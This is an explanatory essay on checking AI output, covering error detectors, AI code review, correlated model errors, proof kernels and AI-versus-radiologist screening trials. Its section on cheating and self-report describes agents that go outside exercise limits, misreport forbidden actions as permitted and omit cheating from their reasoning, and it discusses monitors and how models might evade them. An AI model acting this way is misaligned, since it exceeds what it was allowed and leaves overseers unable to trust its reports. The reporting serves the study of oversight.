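A language model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on this. The software puts the same question to the model several times, at a setting that lets the answers vary. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, so "1887" and "it opened in 1887" count as the same answer. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group.

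Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of zero. If seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, the entropy is about 0.8. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.3. The system abstains when the entropy is above some threshold.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, and a measure based on wording would count that variety as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model. On average, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79 per cent of the time. For entropy without the grouping, the figure was 69 per cent, and chance would give 50.

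A model that learned a false belief in training gives the same wrong answer ten times, so the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The method also cannot detect problems with the question, such as a patient's record filed under the wrong name.

### Looking again at one's own answer

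Another approach is the self-correction that Yang and colleagues modelled, in which the model rereads its answer and revises it. Models that do this miss errors they know how to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on identical errors in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they could fix in someone else's text. For Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, the figure was 41.4 per cent.

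The paper calls this the self-correction blind spot and traces it to training text in which writers seldom stop to correct themselves. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" to the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which would bring a rate of 64.5 per cent down to about 7 per cent.

These figures cover only answers that contain an error, so they don't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong. The blind spot also concerns errors the model can recognise, and "Wait" can't supply knowledge it lacks.

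### Review by a second model

Some of the best measurements of AI review come from software, because a reviewer can prove a bug exists by making the program misbehave. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. The model received the unrepaired code and was credited with finding a bug if it produced an input that the repaired and unrepaired versions handled differently, so nobody had to judge its reasoning to score it.

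Claude Mythos 5 reviewed code containing 21 bugs. When it formed hypotheses about possible faults and tested them, it found 11 bugs from the code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. When it instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. The main difficulty was working out what the program was meant to do.

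Newer models found more of the 21 bugs. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But some models' training data may have included descriptions of the older bugs, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it the code. No model showed any knowledge of nine of the bugs, and Mythos 5.2 had found five of those nine. Five in nine is probably a fairer estimate of its catch rate for unfamiliar bugs than 15 in 21, though nine is a very small sample.

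False alarms seem manageable in this work. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* says outside security firms examined 1,752 flaws reported by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and confirmed 90.6 per cent, leaving about 165 false reports. Calculating how often the model flags sound code would require knowing how much sound code it examined without raising an alarm. Correction was much slower than detection. Software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

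People wrote the code in the 21-bug test, so its results don't show how well one model catches another's mistakes. That depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared blind spots long before language models existed. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, several programmers separately write the same program, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

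Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

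The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. According to the paper's formula, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the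 same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones.

If the second explanation is right, each added automated check will tend to be less effective than the last. Each layer removes idiosyncratic errors, so a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that the next layer also makes.

The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming the versions fail independently overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

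Testing can't easily confirm that programs fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, independence predicts that they will fail together once in ten billion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 30 billion cases without a joint failure.

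*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Some of these pairs were obviously related, but two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so a stronger checker may be less independent of the model it checks.

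*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can miss errors that models share. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, worse than the best single model, at 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

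Those models would have been more useful for flagging errors by disagreeing than for correcting them by voting. The best model was wrong on 9.5 per cent of the questions, and no model was right on 1.6 per cent, so on at least 7.9 per cent the best model was wrong while another was right. A system that abstained whenever any model disagreed would therefore have caught at least 83 per cent of the best model's errors. But it would also have abstained whenever any of the 14 weaker models got a question wrong that the best one had answered correctly, and such questions could have made up most of the test.

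A reviewing model can also be too easily persuaded, and the errors most likely to get past it are the kinds it tends to make itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two outside sources with equal error rates, one whose mistakes are random and one whose mistakes resemble the receiving model's own. The model adopts more mistakes from the second source.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, for which cost was always a major obstacle. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably be more alike than the versions 27 students wrote.

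### What the task leaves out

A checker may fail to report a danger because nobody asked about it, like the software described earlier that grades the spine and ignores a tumour. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a potentially fatal finding, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. When told to report everything clinically significant, four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the two Anthropic models mentioned the dangerous finding in 53 and 48 per cent of cases, and the two OpenAI models in 9 and 8 per cent.

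All four are older models, and one leading model in Shin's wider set resisted the effect. In response to the objection that the models were only following instructions, Shin argues that people fail in the same way and for the same reason. In one experiment, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added to the scan. The instruction to work up a nodule is also the one a hospital would give such a system.

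Shin's remedy was a separate critic with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. Even if all 24 contained an omission, a critic that misses about one in nine omissions could have produced the same result. Still, the result suggests that giving a checker a different question can make it usefully independent, as different training can.

### Cheating and self-report

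The errors discussed so far have been failures of knowledge or attention. An agent, which is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, can also break the rules of the task. A self-monitor then has to report misconduct.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested in hacking exercises with defined limits tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. When researchers later asked the models about suspicious actions, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they described a forbidden action as permitted. AISI allows that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. If so, a model that misread the rules while acting would misread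 them again when questioned, and self-report would not catch the error.

The models' written reasoning was little better as evidence. It often omitted the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI relied on a separate language model to monitor the agents' actions and tested that monitor on examples people identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may still miss some cheating.

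AI agents cheat at widely different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates from 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan warns, in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 separate opportunities.

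Another benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, produced higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating rate of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest recorded, and 78 per cent for Grok. The rates evidently depend on the temptations a test contains, so none of them will carry over exactly to a particular workplace.

A low cheating rate means there is less misconduct to find, which helps the case for relying on AI alone. But it doesn't show how often agents would report the cheating that does occur. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also warns that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. Until studies show that agents reliably report their own misconduct, an agent's assurance that it followed the rules is weak evidence.

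### Rules for releasing laboratory results

Clinical laboratories have let machines release results without a human check for decades. In this process, called autoverification, software compares each result with written rules rather than relying on a confidence estimate from the analyser. It releases the results that pass and holds the rest for a member of staff.

In *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014) describe the rules one hospital's software uses to decide which test results to release without staff review. The software checks for error flags from the analyser, substances in the sample that could interfere with the test, and values outside the range the instrument can measure. It also compares each result with the patient's earlier ones (a delta check) and holds back values that are practically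 impossible in a living person. Over 13 years, the share of results released without staff review rose from 40 to 99.5 per cent.

One rule holds back any sample in which measured albumin exceeds total protein. Albumin is part of that total, so the result must be wrong, usually because of a problem such as a bubble or too little blood in the tube. The rule works however the error arose, because it relies on chemistry, not on the analyser's record of how the measurement went.

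The 99.5 per cent is a release rate, though, and does not measure how many released results were wrong. If a nurse swaps the labels on blood from two healthy patients, every value may be plausible and close to each patient's last result, and both samples would then pass. The rules catch results that conflict with chemistry, the patient's history or the state of the instrument. Laboratories can rely on them so heavily because many errors in this work produce such conflicts.

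### Machine-checked proofs

Some software and most of mathematics can be checked to a much stronger standard. Someone writes the claim in a formal language, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. A person or a model then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates when writing a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the terms used for human checks, a checker with a sound kernel has a catch rate of 100 per cent for invalid proofs. A rejection causes delay but doesn't turn a right output into a wrong one. It also doesn't show that the program is faulty, since the claim may be true even if the submitted proof is invalid.

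Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). They started with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, so Claude turned the tests into mathematical claims about all inputs up to a certain size and wrote proofs of them, which a separate checker, Rocq, verified.

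Some libraries had real faults, which Claude repaired before proving the new versions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which years of ordinary fuzzing had not reached.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits the compiled programs will exit normally, but an image decoder that never crashes can still produce the wrong picture.

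Proof checking therefore depends on a correct specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that somebody must define how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything. The 21-bug experiment also suggests that the specification matters, since Claude found nearly every bug once it had the rule. AI can write specifications too, but according to Inc. Russia, the founders of the verification firm Proofcraft warn that this can give developers a false sense of security. If a model gets a program's purpose wrong, it can specify the wrong behaviour and then produce a valid proof that the program has it.

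*Who watches the watchers* describes a version of zlib, a compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the proof language Lean. Later testing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in behaviour that nobody had specified, and the other was in the supporting code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

In mathematics the specification can be short even when the proof is enormous. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so Lean's kernel checked it. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* ("Why mathematicians still can't read the Riemann proof") says that the people checking the result first read the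 statement and confirmed that it was the right one, using a definition that experts had already reviewed.

### Who checks the checker?

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is broken. An engineer can add a second system to monitor the first, but the second can break too, and so can any added after it. Putting a person at the top doesn't solve this, since people also make errors that somebody else would have to catch.

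Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the same worry about Lean, since one computer is checking another's work. It answers that there is little reason to expect the same mistakes from Claude and Lean's kernel, because Claude is statistical while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages. According to Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

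In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug, which the developers describe in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove, and the developers had a repair ready within an hour of the report. According to the Lean release notes, a second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

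That second point weakens the usual argument for independent checkers, which is that two unrelated bugs will almost never coincide by accident. A prover that keeps trying until something passes is in effect searching for a proof that gets through both checkers, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that a false proof passes. The same kind of search can also help developers find bugs. By September, adversarial testing with AI had exposed three more faults in the kernel, which the Lean developers also fixed.

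An external standard can be fallible and still make the regress of checking each checker manageable. This works for proofs because the kernel that checks them is small, its rules are public, anyone can write another one, and a proof of "False" shows conclusively that something is broken. The specification still depends on people, or at least some source of authority outside the system, to decide what the software is for.

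Some systems can stop safely when their programs disagree, so they don't need another check to decide which program is right before stopping. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the signals red. A fault common to both programs would still have gone unnoticed.

No formal rule defines which patterns in a head scan are a bleed, and abstaining does not make the patient safe, because an untreated bleed can get worse while the case waits. An automated reviewer reads the same image as the first model and may miss some of the same bleeds. To find out whether self-monitoring catches enough errors, a hospital can measure this overlap by comparing both models' readings with an independent reference standard. It would have to repeat the comparison after each update to either model.

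## Diagnosis with and without a clinician

Clinical trials of diagnostic software usually compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't. A good result is a reason to buy the software, but it can't show whether the clinician is still needed, because both groups have clinicians. To test that, researchers need to compare AI alone with the same AI combined with a clinician, and very few have done so outside simulations. Breast screening studies come closest, and they include hundreds of thousands of real patients.

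In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. A screening programme can therefore remove radiologists in stages. It might drop the second reader for some women, then both readers for some women, and finally both readers for everyone.

### One reader instead of two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

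Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. But a higher detection rate may partly reflect overdiagnosis, and it doesn't count the cancers that screening missed. The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

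There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the trial's protocol, AI-supported reading counted as no worse if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20 per cent or more, which it narrowly did. Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women got the all-clear.

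This is strong evidence that a programme can drop many of its second readings if the remaining radiologists use AI, but it doesn't show whether the programme could drop the first reading too. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What radiologists found in scans the software had cleared

A German study called PRAIM also compared a hybrid with unassisted radiologists, but its records contain much more detail about the human check. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. It flagged the most suspicious ones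 only if the radiologist called them clear, using a "safety net" alert that marked an area and prompted a second look.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI group consisted of women for whom at least one had used the viewer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3.

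More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have spread. Taken alone, the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for those in situ. PRAIM was not randomised, and some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

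In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. After disagreements, radiologists discussed 8,032 of them in a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. The other 1,885 recalls were false alarms, so radiologists turned about 94 correct results into false alarms for every cancer they caught that the software had missed. If all errors count equally, a human check on these scans introduces far more errors than it corrects, as the argument for AI alone requires.

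A missed cancer is much worse than a recall that ends in reassurance, and some programmes might accept 94 false alarms to find one cancer. That ratio is high by their usual standards, since recalls across the whole AI group produced about six false alarms for each cancer. Radiologists also need time to read the scans. Eisemann and colleagues measured an average of 39 seconds for a mammogram tagged as normal. If both readings took that long, radiologists spent about 170 hours reading scans with this tag for each cancer they found among them.

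The software was much more productive as a check on the radiologists. Its safety net alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false alarms for each cancer found.

In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz argues for keeping radiologists because they will spot some of the abnormalities that more accurate software misses, which is much the same reason the Andersons give. The 20 cancers in PRAIM support this. But the argument leaves out radiologists' false positives, which make up most of what they flag on scans that the software has confidently cleared.

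The radiologists might have caught more cancers without the tags. The software also classified the control group's mammograms but kept the results hidden. Among the 107,164 that it would have tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain this gap if radiologists searched less carefully after seeing a "normal" tag. However, the counts are small, and the two groups already differed because of how radiologists chose which viewer to use.

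### Mammograms that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which were 56.7 per cent of the total. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 per cent in the actual AI group. Recalls would have been 15 per cent lower than in the control group instead of 2.5 per cent lower.

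This is close to the comparison needed to make the case for removal, but it is only a calculation, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did in the study. Cancer would be about two and a half times as common among those mammograms, and people tend to search better when there is more to find, so the real result might be better. It might also be worse, because if the software had a fault, nobody would look at the scans it wrongly cleared.

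In a prospective study published in March 2026, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 31,301 women (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). One was standard double reading. In the other, scans that the software classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

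The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, so seven more women had further tests for each additional cancer found. Both rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

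| Study | Arrangement compared with unassisted double reading | Scans no radiologist reads | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists with AI | None | 29% more | 2.2% against 2.0% (interim analysis) |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one with AI | None | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer |
| PRAIM, calculated | As above, but scans tagged normal go unread | 56.7% | 16.7% more | 15% fewer |
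| Spanish study | Two radiologists with AI, for scans not classed as low risk | About two-thirds | About 15% more | About 15% more |

The Spanish study did not test a third strategy in which radiologists read every scan with the same AI. Its gains may therefore come from the AI support on the riskier scans, and leaving the others unread may have contributed nothing or even caused a few cancers to be missed. The PRAIM figures suggest that the number missed would be small. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers' conditions for routine use, which include automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. The image checks are needed because no radiologist would see the unread scans and notice if one was too poor to read.

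The prediction in *JAMA* that AI alone will overtake clinician-AI hybrids excludes radiology. Yet for the easiest part of breast screening, radiology has better evidence from real patients for AI working alone than any field the prediction covers.

### AI alone on every mammogram

Having AI read all mammograms without a radiologist is a much bigger step. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested several arrangements on the same women. According to AuntMinnie, it was a prospective study in a screening population and used a commercial system from the company Lunit. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many.

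AI alone was therefore roughly as good at finding cancer as the two people it would replace, while a hybrid found about 6 per cent more than AI alone. The radiologist in the hybrid was a second reader and did not review the AI's conclusions, since doing so would have risked automation bias. An extra reader usually flags more healthy women too, so the higher detection rate alone does not make the hybrid better.

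The results for AI alone were less favourable in an older test on archived mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the software detected 84.6 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3 per cent of healthy women. The average unaided radiologist did better on both measures, with 87.2 and 93.4 per cent. The best results, 89.8 and 94.4 per cent, came when the software cleared the scans it was confident about and a radiologist read the rest with its help.

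PRAIM's viewer grew out of this approach. Software that is worse than a radiologist over the whole caseload can be good enough on the scans that are easy for it. The designers set the threshold for which scans count as easy. A stricter threshold leaves fewer cancers among the cleared scans but more scans for people to read. In one of the archived sets, about 63 per cent of the scans could have gone unread.

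A threshold that works on archived images may not work in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI and the radiologists worked without each other's help. With more than three years of follow-up to reveal missed cancers, the AI detected 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first human reader 43.7 per cent. The AI was slightly worse at clearing healthy women.

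The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. This deliberate check showed that the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. An outside evaluation found that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Routine use had not revealed this weakness, even though clinicians were reading the warnings. Having a person review each case therefore does not replace measuring a system's performance over many cases.

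### Normal chest X-rays and diabetic eyes

In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained the European approval mark for reporting healthy chest X-rays by itself. It issues a final report when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and passes all others to a radiologist. *Beyond autonomy* states that ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent and reports 36.4 per cent of normal X-rays.

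Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 X-rays are normal. At these rates, ChestLink would correctly report about 2,184 of the normal ones and wrongly clear about four of the 4,000 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still read 78 per cent of the X-rays, including most of the normal ones, because the software keeps its error rate low by abstaining often.

A reviewer rechecking the cleared X-rays would have few errors to find. The illustrative reviewer from earlier, who catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of right answers, would catch two of the four missed abnormalities and create about 44 false alarms. Even a reviewer who wrongly changed only one right answer in 1,000 would add about as many errors as they removed. The four misses could still be serious if they were early tumours rather than old scars. The ChestLink figures are for AI alone and include no comparison with the same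 AI under review.

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, assesses patients with diabetes directly, whether or not they have diabetic retinopathy, but it checks for no other disease. The trial behind its American approval compared the AI alone with a reference standard, and no specialist reread the images during the visit. The trial did not test doctors, either alone or working with the AI, so it measured the system's accuracy but not whether a reviewer would improve it.

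If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system with the accuracy measured in that trial would find 174 of them, miss 26 and send 74 healthy patients to a specialist. Missing 26 might be a step backwards for a clinic whose patients all see an eye specialist every year, but it would be an improvement for a clinic whose patients never see one, because all 200 cases would otherwise be missed.

### When nobody would read the scan

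That second clinic has no human check to remove. The same may have been true for some head scans in the Hong Kong hospitals that Muyskens and colleagues mention.

Suppose two hospitals use the same software, and each has 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. At both, the software finds 45 of the bleeds and raises about 48 false alarms. At the first hospital, radiologists would have read the scans within the hour and found 48 bleeds, so using AI alone means three fewer patients get a timely diagnosis. At the second, the scans would have waited until morning, so 45 patients get a timely diagnosis they would not otherwise have had.

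Even when no radiologist is available, a doctor has usually ordered the scan and is treating the patient based on symptoms. A report of "no bleed" could persuade that doctor to send home a patient they would otherwise have kept under observation. For the five patients whose bleeds the software missed, such a report would be worse than none. A hospital can reduce this danger by letting the software raise alarms but never issue an all-clear. The hospital then keeps most of the benefit, and a radiologist can read all the scans later.

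A trial at such a hospital would show that AI alone is better than no reading at all, but it couldn't justify taking the radiologist away from a hospital that has one.

### The dispute over curated facts

A radiologist and an image-reading program start from the same image, but in a consultation someone must first get the facts from a patient, who may not mention the most important symptom. In "On Straw Men and Doormen" (2026), Wachter argued that AI's success with curated facts may not carry over to real consultations, because patients usually don't know which facts matter and a physician draws them out by asking questions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that AI can do this as well, and Wachter published their reply in "Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited".

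Wachter's main evidence was a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford. It found that AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when researchers gave it the written case directly. Neither condition included a clinician, so the comparison doesn't show that a physician would have obtained better information from the laypeople.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler dismiss it as "just a bad study". The participants were not ill. They read about somebody else's symptoms and reported them, and one described "the worst headache of their life" as a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that someone who really had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life.

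They are right that acting as a go-between differs from being a patient, but some of the differences weaken their argument. The participants had the relevant facts in writing, while real patients have to notice their symptoms, remember them and decide that they are worth mentioning. Some patients also play down severe pain. The study may exaggerate the problem or understate it, and its design doesn't support the conclusion that it shows only the danger of putting laypeople between patients and AI.

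Their second reply relies on AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients in writing. In a study with actors as patients, specialists compared AMIE working alone with primary care doctors working without AI. The specialists gave favourable ratings to 97 per cent of AMIE's attempts to draw out the patient's complaint and 50 per cent of the doctors'. The figures were 85 and 50 per cent for past medical history, and 68 and 45 per cent for medication.

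AMIE can evidently ask good questions. But *Beyond autonomy* notes that the conversations were entirely in text, with unlimited time and no clinical responsibility. Text suits a language model better than it suits a doctor, who normally watches and examines the patient. The actors also worked from prepared cases, so although AMIE had to ask for the facts, someone had already decided which symptoms belonged to the illness.

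There is less evidence on how AMIE performs with real patients. An anonymous reader's comment on Prasad's essay about the *JAMA* article mentions a later test with 100 real patients, in which a physician supervised every conversation, and gives a result of 56 per cent. The commenter presents this as a fall from AMIE's success with actors, but nobody can conclude that without knowing both what the figure measures and how doctors did with the same patients. Because of the supervision, the test was also not a trial of AI working alone.

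The most relevant study in the dispute, by Zeltzer and colleagues, examined 461 real online urgent care visits. Shahriar describes the system in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. Patients answered about 25 questions in a five-minute chat, and the software also drew on their medical records. When its confidence was high, it recommended a diagnosis and treatment before the patient met a physician online. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the AI's initial recommendations were better than the physicians' final ones, even though the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations.

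This study compares AI alone with a hybrid on real patients, which is the evidence the argument for removing the human check needs. It is also good evidence against the claim that AI needs a physician to ask the questions. However, Emanuel and Baker-Butler overstate it when they say that the AI gathered the information directly from patients, because some of it came from the medical record, which earlier clinicians had written.

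The software also made recommendations only when it was confident, so the comparison favoured the AI by leaving out the cases that were hardest for it. That is fair if the proposal is to let AI handle only the cases it is confident about, but it can't support a claim about urgent care as a whole. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. If many ignored the advice, the study compared AI with more or less unaided doctors, and the result is little evidence of what happens when doctors deliberately check an AI's work.

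A physician saw every patient and could act on something that the chat had missed, so the AI's recommendations did not take effect by themselves. Shahriar adds that decisions about treatment are much harder to score than images or tissue samples. A biopsy can show whether someone has coeliac disease, but no equivalent test may exist for the best way to manage a patient with an uncertain illness.

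An experiment from a Boston emergency department falls between tests on prepared cases and tests on live patients. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, the brief notes taken when 76 real patients arrived. The model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of cases. Two senior doctors without AI did so in 55 and 50 per cent. With only 76 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

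AI did well with rough, incomplete notes, so it doesn't need a tidy textbook case. But a member of staff had still looked at the patient, measured the vital signs and chosen what to write down. The experiment therefore separates tidy facts from facts selected by someone trained, two meanings of "curated" that the dispute tends to blur. It is harder to tell whether AI can cope without that selection, and Zeltzer's study only partly answers the question.

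The commenter on Prasad's essay also questions studies in which doctors fail to improve on AI, because all the facts in a prepared case are true and a doctor has no false ones to correct. In a real record, a mistaken diagnosis from ten years ago may reappear in every later note. If doctors often catch that kind of error, studies with prepared cases underestimate how many errors they catch.

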